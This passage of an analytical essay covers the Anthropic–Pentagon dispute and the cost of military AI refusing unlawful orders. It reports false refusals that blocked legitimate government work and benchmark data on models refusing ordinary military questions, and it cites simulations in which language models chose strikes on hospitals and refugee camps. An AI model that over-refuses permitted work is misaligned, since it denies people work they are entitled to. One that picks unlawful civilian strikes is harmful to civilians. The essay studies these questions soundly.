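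A contract is also a weak way to close a gap in the law. It binds only one company and one customer, and it stops working once the customer finds a supplier with fewer scruples, as the Pentagon quickly did. Only Congress can set a limit that applies whichever model the military buys. Supporters of Anthropic's position can accept this and still argue that a temporary limit is better than none while Congress decides.

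### Did a refusal ever harm an operation?

Neither side showed that it had. The government relied on a set of refusals at a health agency, a question about a military raid, and the possibility of a shutdown.

The refusals took place in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's needs, and nothing in the record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the D.C. Circuit cited refusals of government tasks as support for the designation, even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

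These false refusals are the only evidence in the case of a model declining official work, and both sides gave them too little attention. Safeguards meant for the general public blocked people with a legitimate reason to ask. The repair also took time. An email from the contract talks, which began in December, described the problem as "almost resolved". A unit in combat could not wait that long, though a health agency can. The Pentagon, however, used a different version, Claude Gov, whose monitoring software records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything. Claude Gov's training might still lead it to refuse a request, though Anthropic's government customers had given only positive feedback on performance.

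An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive operation. Media reports link the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and say that the company raised its concerns with Palantir, a defence software firm. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might stop its software from working. Anthropic suggested that it was a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to prevent it. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael's alarm at a mere question shows how little doubt a military will tolerate in a supplier during an operation.

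The claim that Anthropic might shut Claude down did not hold up. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or switch it off before or during an operation. By 24 March, in his next declaration, he discussed only the risk in future updates. Anthropic had submitted evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government offered nothing to rebut this. Its lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

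Anthropic's evidence had different gaps. Amodei's emails refer to Claude's "edge cases, and failure modes", but Judge Lin's order reports Amodei's conclusion about autonomous weapons without any supporting test results. The company's record of trouble-free service also doesn't prove that its two exceptions were harmless. The order describes no mission that either exception had stopped, so nobody learned what would have happened if one had.

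Michael later described the restrictions more broadly. Freedom Bunker quotes him as complaining on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic barred the use of its software for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Both courts mention only the two exceptions as of the break. A ban on battlefield management would hamper a military far more than a ban on autonomous killing, so Michael's version would strengthen the Pentagon's case if it were accurate. He gave no example of an operation that the restrictions had harmed.

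The documented disruption came from the ban itself. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, and trade associations told Judge Lin about terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and firms that had to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Any change of supplier would cause some of this, but the government chose to give up a capability during a war despite its concern about losing capabilities in wartime.

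### Vendor limits and unlawful orders

Anthropic's exceptions were limits set by the vendor, and they existed only in the contract. The company could not enforce them through its technology or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. An officer who used Claude in an autonomous weapon would have broken the contract, but its terms would not have made Claude refuse.

In his memo, Michael objected to terms that would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law", and Hegseth demanded access for every *lawful* purpose. A system that refused only unlawful orders would take away nothing that either man claimed a right to. The wording of an "all lawful uses" clause would allow a state to sign it and still build such systems. The dispute did not concern refusals of unlawful orders, so it is not evidence for or against the claim that they put a military at a disadvantage.

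Parts of the Pentagon's argument would still apply to a machine that checked orders against the law. The clause leaves open who decides what is lawful. When the Pentagon decides, its lawyers' reading is final, but a machine that could refuse orders would apply its own reading to each order as it came, and would sometimes be wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying of Claude that "it might not work in ways the government wants it to work". A commander whose strike the machine had wrongly blocked would have much the same complaint. But the machine would at least be his own side's, so his superiors could test, adjust and overrule it without asking a company.

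The September ruling may matter most to suppliers who want to build in refusal without being asked. If the 2018 law applies regardless of a company's motives, it could cover a firm that trained its model to refuse war crimes, because the firm would be denying its user a function. The government would then have to make the awkward argument that a function it may not lawfully use still counts. A firm that refused on a disputed reading of the law would be more exposed, because the Pentagon could say that the blocked order was lawful. Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any replacement for Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier facing that risk would be unwise to add a legal check that the Pentagon had not requested. Unless the full court changes the ruling, American military AI will probably refuse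 unlawful orders only if the Pentagon requires it to.

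## How much speed and firepower would refusing unlawful orders cost?

The Anthropic case produced no example of a refusal that harmed an operation, so the military disadvantage of refusal has to be estimated from its parts. Officers who worry about refusal usually worry about speed. Watson argues in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* that AI is moving military advantage from firepower to "decision tempo", as targeting cycles shrink from hours to minutes to seconds. Legal review is among the things that have traditionally slowed the use of force. Watson offers no measurements and also wants armies to govern their own speed, but explains why a few seconds might matter.

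### Where the cost comes from

A system that can refuse unlawful orders needs computing time to compare each order with the law, including the great majority that it will approve. An army can avoid much of this delay by running the check while the crew prepares to fire, as in Grimal and Pollard's design, which repeats its checks in a loop. The check then delays firing only if it takes longer than the preparation.

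False refusals reduce firepower because a target that should have been hit survives unless someone corrects the mistake. Correcting it takes a person's time, and the target may move before that person decides. A state can save the reviewer's time by not letting anyone overrule the machine, but it then loses every lawful strike the machine wrongly blocks.

The state also gives up the unlawful attacks that the system stops. Past wars provide some evidence about whether such attacks bring any military gain. Some of the attacks stopped would have been accidents. For example, a commander who doesn't know that a building is a working hospital is better off if the system refuses to strike it.

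### An illustration with 10,000 orders

This example uses invented numbers to show how many more lawful orders a system blocks as its error rate rises. Commanders issue 10,000 strike orders, of which 100 are unlawful. The system stops 80 of the unlawful orders and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the 9,900 lawful ones, which is 99, so 55 per cent of its 179 refusals are mistakes. If it wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the lawful orders, it blocks 990 of them, and 93 per cent of its 1,070 refusals are mistakes. In both cases 20 unlawful orders go through.

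If a person needs five minutes to settle each refusal, review would take about 15 hours at the lower error rate and about 89 hours at the higher one. Spread over a 100-day campaign, that is nine minutes a day at the lower rate and a little under an hour at the higher, which one officer could fit in among other duties. If all 10,000 orders came on a single day, the lower rate would occupy one reviewer for 15 hours, and the higher rate would require four people working around the clock. Even these staffing figures assume that refusals arrive evenly, which they would not do in a battle.

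The American advocacy group ARI proposed in 2026 that Congress guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon kills. Five seconds for each of the 10,000 orders would add up to about 14 hours. Spending five minutes on each of the 179 refusals would take about the same amount of human time, but all of it would go to the orders most likely to be unlawful.

If reviewers reinstate every lawful order the AI refused and the targets are still there, the army loses no strikes and only delays 1 or 10 per cent of them by five minutes. If nobody can review the refusals, the army loses 99 lawful strikes at the 1 per cent refusal rate or 990 at the 10 per cent rate.

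A high error rate would probably also make the review less reliable. A reviewer who finds that only one refusal in thirteen is justified will be tempted to override them all, and the 80 unlawful orders would then go ahead with human approval. A reviewer could also uphold mistaken refusals because of automation bias, which ARI describes as an uncritical trust in machine output that gets worse as time gets shorter.

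### How long there is to decide

Whether an army can afford five minutes, or even five seconds, depends on the kind of combat.

| Setting | Time to decide | Can a person settle a refusal? | What a false refusal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strikes | Hours or days | Yes | A short delay |
| Fast-moving targets | Minutes | Sometimes | The target may escape |
| Missile defence | Seconds | No | The missile may get through |
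| Drone swarms | Seconds or minutes per target | Only if refusals are few | A drone must find another target |
| Weapons cut off from operators | Varies, but nobody can be reached | No | The strike, unless the weapon finds another target |

A strike planned the day before leaves time for review even at the 10 per cent error rate. Military lawyers commonly examine such strikes already, so a refusal would mostly help them decide which to review first.

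When a target may soon move away, someone close to the decision has to review the refusal. A five-minute review leaves time to hit a rocket launcher that will drive away in ten minutes, but not one that will leave in four. Review time also depends on the reason for the refusal. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes warning systems that look for passing civilians, or for the symbols on humanitarian sites, and can pause an engagement. A commander who sees that the system paused because a bus drove into view may need only seconds to agree.

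Missile defence is too fast for any of this. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to ARI, the operator of a Patriot air-defence battery had less than ten seconds between detecting a friendly Tornado jet and hitting it. ARI estimates that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that extra time helps up to about seven. The research it cites includes a laboratory study of car drivers, so these figures are a rough guide to a missile crew. ARI would exempt time-critical defences from its five-second rule.

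A human step can also fail under this pressure. After the Tornado accident, the US Army kept its Patriot launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate act. A tactical director then ordered the launchers to be ready, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft. Any legal check in missile defence would therefore have to be automatic and narrow. An incoming missile is a lawful target, so the check would have little reason to block a launch unless the system had mistaken an airliner for a missile. A refusal limited to such cases should seldom be wrong, but a wrong one could kill the people the battery protects.

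Drone swarms are harder because of their numbers, which, as Mishra and colleagues note, could overwhelm even advanced defences. If 200 drones each propose one lawful target within ten minutes, a system with a 1 per cent error rate wrongly refuses two, and one reviewer has just enough time to settle both. At 10 per cent it refuses 20, which would take ten reviewers. But a refused drone can attack something else while it waits, so these figures overstate the swarm's loss. A unit defending itself against a swarm has the same problem as a missile battery.

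When an enemy jams communications, no reviewer can overturn a weapon's refusal, so every mistaken refusal loses a strike unless the weapon can find another target. ARI calls jamming the strongest case for autonomy, because a weapon that cannot act alone is useless once it loses contact.

Such weapons also have to run their checks on small onboard computers. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small language models on a gaming laptop, with a five-second limit for each tactical decision. At full size the models took 27 to 31 seconds. Compression cut this to 17 to 20 seconds, but they still met the limit in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios. Compression also made their plans less lawful. One model's plans respected 31 per cent of the legal constraints before compression and 7.5 per cent afterwards. However, these models were writing whole plans of attack. A program that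 only compared a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites should need far less time, though it would miss any hospital that was not on the list.

In any of these settings, the error rate may be higher than it was in testing. ARI describes how Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for analysing imagery, was trained on pictures of Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until it received new ones. A legal check trained to recognise civilian vehicles in one country could make more mistakes in another. An enemy can also cause errors on purpose. Researchers have stuck tape on a stop sign and got image-recognition software to read it as a speed limit sign, and a similar trick might make software mistake a tank for an ambulance.

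### How language models behave on military tasks

Published tests give a first idea of real error rates, but none covers a system built to check orders against the law of war. Most are of general-purpose language models, which militaries have begun to adopt.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, studied what such models do when they choose the targets themselves. The study used 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each crisis, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each country could take three actions a turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as ports and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

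At least one civilian strike occurred in 16.7 per cent of Gemini's runs, about a third of GPT-4o's and 66.7 per cent of LLaMA's. Gemini averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and LLaMA 3.47. If every country used its full allowance, a run contained 252 actions, so civilian strikes made up about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA's actions. Even at that small share, a single deliberate attack on a working hospital would be a war crime. Across all three models, estimated civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

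Drinkall concedes that a list in which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged violence. The study has no human players for comparison, and the only statistically reliable difference in average civilian strikes is between Gemini and LLaMA. But it does show the kind of choice a legal check would have to catch.

Models do much better when someone openly asks for a crime. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models prompts that plainly violated the law of war. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework*, most models refused over 90 per cent of the 322 prompts. GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent, yet it had struck civilian targets in a third of Drinkall's runs. The two tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can recognise an unlawful attack when a user describes it and still choose one from a list of options. Technical wording and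 requests for code also exposed weaknesses in the models' refusals.

Li and colleagues examined both refusals and unlawful choices. They turned 136 conflicts since 1945 into anonymous scenarios with legal complications such as human shields, and asked nine models for a plan. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 per cent of the scenarios, Gemini 3.1 Pro 10.3 per cent and GPT-5.4 Pro 18.4 per cent. The six open models refused between 0.7 and 5.1 per cent. Claude's plans respected 92 per cent of the legal constraints, the highest score, while the weakest small model's plans respected 31 per cent. When the researchers removed information from the scenarios, the models simplified the problem, sometimes to a comparison of troop numbers, instead of becoming cautious or asking for clarification.

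The refusals had little to do with the law. All three commercial models refused scenarios drawn from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, which were just as violent. A system that refuses more often is therefore not necessarily more lawful. But Li and colleagues go too far in concluding that refusal and legal compliance are "completely decoupled", since the small models that refused least also broke the law most. Asking models to reason step by step raised compliance by 3.8 percentage points on average, but presumably slowed them down.

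Three of the tested models also graded the answers, using checklists written by experts in military law. In a trial on 27 scenarios, models using such checklists gave the same grades as human experts about 89 per cent of the time, so small differences between the leading models' scores mean little.

Estimates of how often models refuse *legitimate* military requests range from almost never to almost always. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) report the highest figures in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask, and 31 public models flatly refused between 25.8 per cent (DeepSeek R1) and 98.2 per cent (Amazon's Nova 2 Lite) of the questions. But the veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates don't show how often models would refuse in everyday military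 use. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and argues for zero refusals.

At the other extreme, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7 per cent. Johns and colleagues had checked the questions by hand to keep violence out of them, which probably lowered the figure. The few refusals tended to be on questions about when troops may open fire and how to treat detainees, where refusals would harm a unit most. GPT-5 Mini, which took both tests, refused 94.7 per cent of the veterans' questions and at most 1.7 per cent of the multiple-choice ones.

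Because of this gap, a model has no single false-refusal rate. The 1 per cent rate in the illustration is close to what Johns and colleagues found, and the 10 per cent rate is close to what the leading commercial models did in Li and colleagues' scenarios. Most of these refusals appear to be reactions to violent words or sensitive topics by models trained for the general public. They are poor evidence about a system that refuses because an order is unlawful, and a military supplier could in principle train many of them away while keeping refusals based on law.

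Explaining the purpose of a request does not always reduce refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026) found that adding a claim of legal authority to harmless requests made four small models refuse more often, and that the effect was much stronger in French than in German. The requests came from a criminal-law setting, but military users may well have the same problem, so an officer who tells an AI system that a strike has legal approval might make it more likely to refuse.

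### What nobody has measured

The laboratories' own safety tests do not fill the gap. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that the tests used to decide whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support, even though language models helped identify and rank targets in Iran.

No published study appears to have measured whether refusal changes the outcome of an exercise or an operation. The existing tests count refusals and score plans on paper, and a refusal never lets an enemy escape in any of them. Drinkall's simulations come closest to a war, but the models in them received no orders they could refuse.

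There are also no public figures for several numbers in the illustration: the share of strike orders that are unlawful, the number of unlawful orders a purpose-built check would catch among thousands of lawful ones, and the time a commander needs to settle a refusal. Armed forces may have some of this information in classified files.

An army could measure much of the loss in speed and firepower in an ordinary exercise. The same unit would fight the same scenario several times, with the legal check sometimes on and sometimes off, and the organisers would plant a few unlawful orders among the lawful ones. Umpires would count the lawful targets missed, the minutes lost and the unlawful strikes stopped, and record who won. The scenario would have to include jamming and moving targets, because an exercise with only planned strikes would probably show almost no loss.

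## Do armies that keep the law of war fight worse?

A legal check causes delays and mistaken refusals, and the state also loses whatever it would have gained from the unlawful attacks that the check stops. If those attacks don't help win wars, the delays and mistaken refusals are the only disadvantages.

Researchers studying this question count harm to civilians, which lawful attacks can also cause. No researcher has sorted a war's attacks into lawful and unlawful ones and compared the results. The best studies cover incidents ranging from plainly criminal shelling to accidents that may have broken no rule.

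### Shelled villages in Chechnya

The strongest evidence that unlawful violence can work comes from Russia's second war in Chechnya. Lyall (2009), in *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, studied 159 Russian artillery strikes on or near populated places between 2000 and 2005. The strikes followed almost no pattern, which made them useful for research. The base at Shali fired 71 per cent of them, mostly as "harassment and interdiction", which meant shelling at random times to make movement dangerous. The base at Khankala fired the rest, mainly by accident or because crews were drunk.

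Lyall paired each shelled village with an unshelled one that was similar in population, poverty, altitude, recent insurgent attacks and other respects. He then compared the number of insurgent attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. Attacks fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages, but only from 2.15 to 2.05 in the unshelled ones. The difference between the two declines amounts to a 24 per cent reduction in attacks, which Lyall attributes to the shelling.

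Lyall estimates that the shelling prevented about 81 attacks and saved the lives of about 71 Russian soldiers and allied militiamen, though the statistical range runs from 25 to 120. The same strikes killed at least 265 people. Attacks did not rise in neighbouring villages, so the insurgents had not simply moved there. Lyall suggests that shelling can turn villagers against the insurgents who draw the fire, and that insurgents who depend on a village have to listen when its people ask them to stop.

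A writer on the academic blog Duck of Minerva doubts that the Shali barrages were random. If Russian gunners picked villages for reasons Lyall could not see, his pairs would be less alike than they look. A bigger limitation is that both groups of villages lived through Russian sweeps, in which troops sealed off a settlement to search it and often abducted or killed people. Lyall therefore measured the effect of one more barrage on people who already lived in terror. He could not compare terror with restraint, because the Russian army never tried restraint. He also warns against drawing conclusions about whole wars from a 90-day window.

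### Bombed hamlets in Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, studied who controlled South Vietnamese hamlets after US aircraft bombed them. They combined US officers' wartime ratings of more than 10,000 hamlets with a US log of where aircraft dropped their bombs. The ratings used a five-step scale, from full government control to full control by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The researchers counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike landed within two kilometres of its centre, and followed control from July to December 1969.

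US aircraft mostly bombed areas the Viet Cong already held, so a simple comparison would link bombing to communist control even if the bombing had worked. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that started at the same level of control. Among hamlets the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, they still fully controlled 74 per cent of those bombed in September when December came, against 51 per cent of the others. Among hamlets under moderate Viet Cong control, 39 per cent of the bombed ones had shifted towards the government by December, compared with half of the unbombed ones.

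They then compared bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that closely resembled them in population, terrain, wealth and earlier control. Bombing made a hamlet under moderate government control about 10 percentage points less likely to stay that way.

Another of their tests uses earlier shifts in control to separate the effect of bombing from its causes. It also finds that bombing helped the Viet Cong, but the estimated effect is too large to be credible. In one version, bombing moved a hamlet by more than nine points on a scale from 1 to 5. Critics have also long accused the officers who rated the hamlets of exaggerating American success. Kocher and colleagues reply that general optimism would not explain why bombed hamlets did worse than others rated the same way. Their data also contain no direct measure of ground fighting, which affected who held a hamlet.

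Dell and Querubin reached a similar conclusion by a stronger method. The US military used an algorithm to help choose air targets, and the algorithm rounded its scores, so two hamlets with almost the same score could receive different amounts of bombing because of rounding alone. Bombing increased the insurgents' military and political activity and weakened local government. They also compared neighbouring military regions whose commanders had fought differently. Heavy firepower plausibly led to more insurgent attacks and worse attitudes towards the United States than an approach aimed at winning people over.

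Much of this bombing complied with American rules. A Vietnamese province chief or a higher official had to approve each air strike, and pilots had to warn the inhabitants of a populated place unless a ground operation was under way there. According to Kocher and colleagues, approval was easy to get. A machine that enforced those rules would probably have allowed much of the bombing that backfired. The Vietnam studies are therefore better evidence that killing fewer civilians helps an army than that refusing unlawful orders does.

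### Civilian deaths in Iraq

Condra and Shapiro studied accidental civilian deaths in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012). They counted insurgent attacks and civilian deaths in each of Iraq's 104 districts for every week from February 2004 to February 2009. They took the attacks, about 169,000 in all, from US military reports, and the deaths from Iraq Body Count, which compiles media, hospital and morgue records. They argue that, in a district with a given level of violence, luck largely determines whether a stray round hits a civilian. If so, a rise in attacks after such a death is probably a reaction to it.

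One of Condra and Shapiro's methods compares weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence. For each civilian the US-led Coalition killed, insurgents made 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people the following week. The typical Coalition incident killed two civilians, which implies about 0.9 extra attacks in an average-sized district. The effect lasted two to five weeks. Attacks fell after insurgents killed civilians, but the evidence for this is weaker. Condra and Shapiro put the fall at about 3.6 attacks after a typical incident in a mid-sized district of mixed population, though their per-death estimate implies only about 0.4.

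The paper's main regression also shows more attacks after Coalition killings, but its estimate per death is about sixty times smaller than the one from the comparison of similar weeks, so the paper supports the direction of the effect much better than its size. The effect appears only in the more urban districts, and the abstract and tables are inconsistent about whether people in mixed districts reacted against the Coalition at all.

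Condra and Shapiro explain this by arguing that civilians decide how much to tell the Coalition about insurgents. After Coalition forces killed civilians, there were more shootings and roadside bombings, which a tip-off can stop, but rocket and mortar fire did not increase. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing*, Shaver and Shapiro (2021) tested this explanation directly with newly declassified records of tips. They found that Iraqis gave the Coalition less information after its forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did.

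### The 2009 directive in Afghanistan

American commanders were already acting on the theory that harming civilians reduces their cooperation. In January 2009 Defense Secretary Robert Gates told the Senate that civilian casualties were doing "enormous harm" in Afghanistan and that Afghans might come to see the foreign forces as part of the problem. US officials cited the loss of civilian cooperation as one reason for the stricter rules they introduced that year (Shaver and Shapiro 2017).

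General Stanley McChrystal issued those rules in a tactical directive in July 2009, soon after he took command of the NATO-led force. His predecessor, General David McKiernan, had issued a milder one in September 2008. McChrystal allowed air strikes and artillery fire on homes only under narrow conditions. Troops could call in an air strike on a house if they had no other way to save their own lives. He also wanted Afghan forces to lead any entry into a house, and he banned firing into mosques except in self-defence.

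The directive was stricter than the law of war, which allows a proportionate strike on a house that fighters are shooting from. McChrystal wanted his troops to consider leaving instead. The directive is therefore a harder test than refusing unlawful orders, because his forces also gave up lawful strikes.

The UN mission in Afghanistan counted about 830 civilians killed by Afghan government and foreign forces in 2008, 600 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Total civilian deaths rose over the same years because insurgents killed more civilians. Coalition troop deaths also rose, from just under 300 in 2008 to just over 500 in 2009 and about 700 in 2010.

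Critics of the directive point to the rise in soldiers' deaths, but the United States roughly tripled its force over the same period, to about 100,000 troops. It sent many of the new arrivals into Taliban strongholds in Helmand and Kandahar, where more soldiers would have died under any rules. The fall in civilian deaths is easier to attribute to the directive, because it happened while the force was growing and fighting more.

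The complaint that the directive endangered troops drew on an ambush in September 2009, when insurgents attacked American trainers and Afghan soldiers near the village of Ganjgal in eastern Afghanistan. The trainers called for artillery and air support, and officers at a distant operations centre refused or delayed much of it. Five Americans died in the ambush or later of their wounds. Early press reports blamed the new rules, but an Army investigation blamed negligent leadership at the operations centre.

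These two explanations are related, because an officer who fears punishment for killing civilians may refuse a request that the directive allows. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal, kept the main limits when he revised the directive in August 2010, but he barred his subordinates from adding restrictions without his approval. Some of them had presumably done so. Designers of a system that can refuse orders could make the same mistake by setting it to refuse in every doubtful case, so that nobody could blame them for an unlawful strike.

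*The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) provides some evidence on whether the restraint paid off. In Afghanistan, the researchers found no immediate rise in violence after foreign forces killed civilians, and no reaction to deaths in distant areas. But they found a slower local rise, which they interpreted as a sign of revenge and recruitment. RFE/RL reported that Shapiro called the choice between protecting civilians and protecting troops a false one. He estimated that avoiding two incidents that harmed civilians meant one fewer attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks, and that in Helmand avoiding ten such incidents meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

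His figures do not settle the dispute because they include the attacks that restraint prevented but not the soldiers who were hurt because a strike never came. Suppose troops in Helmand had to hold back fifty strikes to avoid ten incidents. If holding back those strikes led to two American casualties, restraint would have hurt more soldiers than it protected, but if it led to none, Shapiro would be right. Ganjgal shows that a lack of fire support can kill, but a single ambush cannot show how often it did.

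### Why the studies of insurgency disagree

Lyall found that indiscriminate violence in Chechnya reduced attacks, but the Vietnam and Iraq studies found that killing civilians helped the insurgents. Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Kocher and colleagues point out that insurgents who fully control a village have little reason to attack anyone there, so a fall in attacks may mean that the insurgents have won. This objection is fair in general but probably does not fully explain the Chechen result. Lyall reports that the number of active insurgents fell from 10,000–12,000 at the start of the war to 500–750 by 2005, which does not look like a movement taking over villages.

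The insurgents were also different. Chechen fighters worked in groups of 10 to 25, organised by village, and their neighbours could put pressure on them. The Viet Cong had a national party hierarchy and help from North Vietnam. Villagers who wanted the Viet Cong to leave had much less influence over them.

The studies also compare different things. Condra and Shapiro compared weeks in which Coalition forces killed more civilians with weeks in which they killed fewer. Those forces needed tips from civilians and tried to win them over. Lyall compared Chechens who had suffered sweeps and shelling with Chechens who had suffered only sweeps. Russian forces could probably expect few voluntary tips from either group, so they had less goodwill to lose.

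If the revenge that Condra and colleagues describe in Afghanistan builds up over months, a short study would miss some of it. Lyall looked for such a delay and found that the chance of a first attack after a strike was highest in the first two weeks and then declined. But his data would not include a son who joined the insurgents two years after a shell killed his father. The studies also disagree about Iraq. Condra and colleagues found no reaction there like the one in Afghanistan, but two years later Condra and Shapiro reported a quick reaction.

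A law-abiding state deciding whether to install a legal check is more like the Coalition in Iraq than Russia in Chechnya. It would not organise regular sweeps with abductions and killings, so a system that can refuse unlawful orders would mostly stop occasional unlawful strikes, some of them mistakes. Such strikes might anger people without frightening them into obedience. None of these studies tests that idea directly, but it fits their results better than the view that a decent army would gain from occasionally breaking the rules.

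### Wars between states

In a war between states, what villagers tell patrols usually matters less, but an army may attack civilians to make their government give in. *Bombing to Win* (Pape, 1996) describes a famous case where this failed. Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War did not force Britain out of the war, but it did bring the United States in. Pape also argued that killing an enemy's civilians tends to make their whole society resist harder.

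Individual cases cannot settle the question, because supporters of harsh methods can list winners who used them. Downes built a dataset of all wars between states from 1816 to 2003. According to a review published by the Carnegie Council, his term "civilian victimization" covers both deliberate attacks on civilians and military strategies that fail to distinguish them from combatants.

*Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* (Downes, 2006) found two main reasons why states attack civilians. Some are desperate to win, and to save their own soldiers' lives, in long wars of attrition. Others want to conquer and annex territory and see its inhabitants as a threat. Both reasons distort any simple comparison of how often states win when they attack civilians and when they don't.

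Attacking civilians can appear to make a state more likely to lose, even if it has no effect, because desperate states are more likely to do it. Suppose 50 desperate states each have a 30 per cent chance of winning and 50 confident ones each have a 60 per cent chance, whatever they do to civilians. If 40 of the desperate states and 10 of the confident ones attack civilians, those 50 will win 36 per cent of their wars and the other 50 will win 54 per cent. Conquest can make attacking civilians appear to help, because a state can usually expel people from a province only after its army has occupied it, so it is often already winning when the expulsions begin.

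*It's a Crime, but Is It a Blunder?* (Cochran and Downes, 2010) addresses this by separating two kinds of victimisation in the same period. In coercive victimisation, a state attacks civilians to persuade their government to surrender. In eliminationist victimisation, it removes a group of people from territory it wants. A state that does not intend to expel anyone loses nothing when its machines refuse to help with expulsions, even if expulsions help conquerors hold land. What matters for such a state is whether coercion works, and the submarine campaign and Pape's argument suggest it often fails.

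The data have limits that no statistical method can fix. Downes estimates that between 43 and 54 million noncombatants died because of war in the 20th century. *Victims of War*, a review of his book in the Wilson Quarterly, points out that such figures are imprecise and that nobody knows the civilian losses of the First World War even to the nearest million. Downes also uses "civilian" and "noncombatant" interchangeably, though some civilians fight and some military personnel, such as doctors, do not.

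The wartime record of democracies complicates the idea that keeping the law helps armies win. Downes argues in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that democracies have been especially likely to attack civilians when desperate. In the Gulf War of 1991 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, they could win quickly without deliberately attacking civilians because their enemies were much weaker. Their restraint may have resulted from their strength, in which case their victories are not evidence that restraint helped them win.

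### Do soldiers surrender more readily to armies that treat prisoners well?

Keeping the law could also help an army win by encouraging enemy soldiers to surrender. A soldier under attack has to guess whether captivity is safer than fighting on, partly from the other side's reputation. The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam argued that soldiers surrender more readily to democracies because they expect decent treatment. An enemy who surrenders is out of the war, and capturing him is usually easier than killing him.

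The Second World War is the usual example. In the spring of 1945, many German units fled west to surrender to the Americans and British rather than the Soviets. More than three million Soviet prisoners died in German captivity, and Soviet soldiers who learned of this had good reason to keep fighting.

The effect of an army's reputation for treating prisoners well is hard to separate from the other reasons soldiers surrender. Soldiers give up in large numbers when they are surrounded, hungry or obviously losing. Tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers surrendered to the US-led coalition in 1991, after weeks of bombing had cut off many of their supplies. The Germans who fled west also feared revenge for what their own army had done in the Soviet Union. Democracies have often been richer and better armed than their enemies, so in a simple comparison, surrenders caused by their firepower could appear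 to result from their treatment of prisoners.

Even so, mistreating prisoners brings hardly any military gain to justify the risk. A system that refused to fire on people who had surrendered would help an army keep its reputation for sparing them, because soldiers who see machines kill people with raised hands are less likely to surrender. Recognising a surrender is difficult, however. In Ukraine, some Russian soldiers have surrendered to drones, which then guided them to Ukrainian lines. A machine that missed the signal could kill someone trying to surrender, while one that accepted it too readily could let a soldier pretend to surrender and then attack.

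### What carries over to a war between major powers fought with AI

Much of the best evidence concerns tips that villagers give soldiers. Tips would matter little in a battle between fleets or missile forces, so the extra attacks that followed civilian deaths in Iraq are a poor guide to such a battle. Tips would matter if one power occupied part of the other's territory, because its troops would need the inhabitants to tell them who was planting bombs.

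In any war, a missile that hits a block of flats cannot also hit an airfield, and in a long war between industrial powers both sides may run short of missiles. Attacking the flats would make military sense only if it weakened the enemy's will or production more than the airfield strike would have weakened its air force. The evidence on coercion gives little reason to expect this. But attacks on power stations, ports and railways could do much more military damage than attacks on homes, and some of them are lawful, so a system that can refuse unlawful orders would have to allow the lawful ones.

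Surrender will matter as long as people do much of the fighting. If drones do more of it, an army's reputation for treating prisoners well will lead fewer enemy soldiers to surrender, since a drone cannot decide to give up. That reputation could still matter to the crews, engineers and infantry behind the drones.

AI could also increase the number of strikes, as Israel's use of it in Gaza suggests. If each incident that kills civilians provokes some reaction, as in Iraq, more strikes will provoke more reaction. A system that refuses unlawful orders does not limit the number of lawful strikes, so a state that wanted to avoid this reaction would need stricter limits like McChrystal's and would have to forgo some lawful targets.

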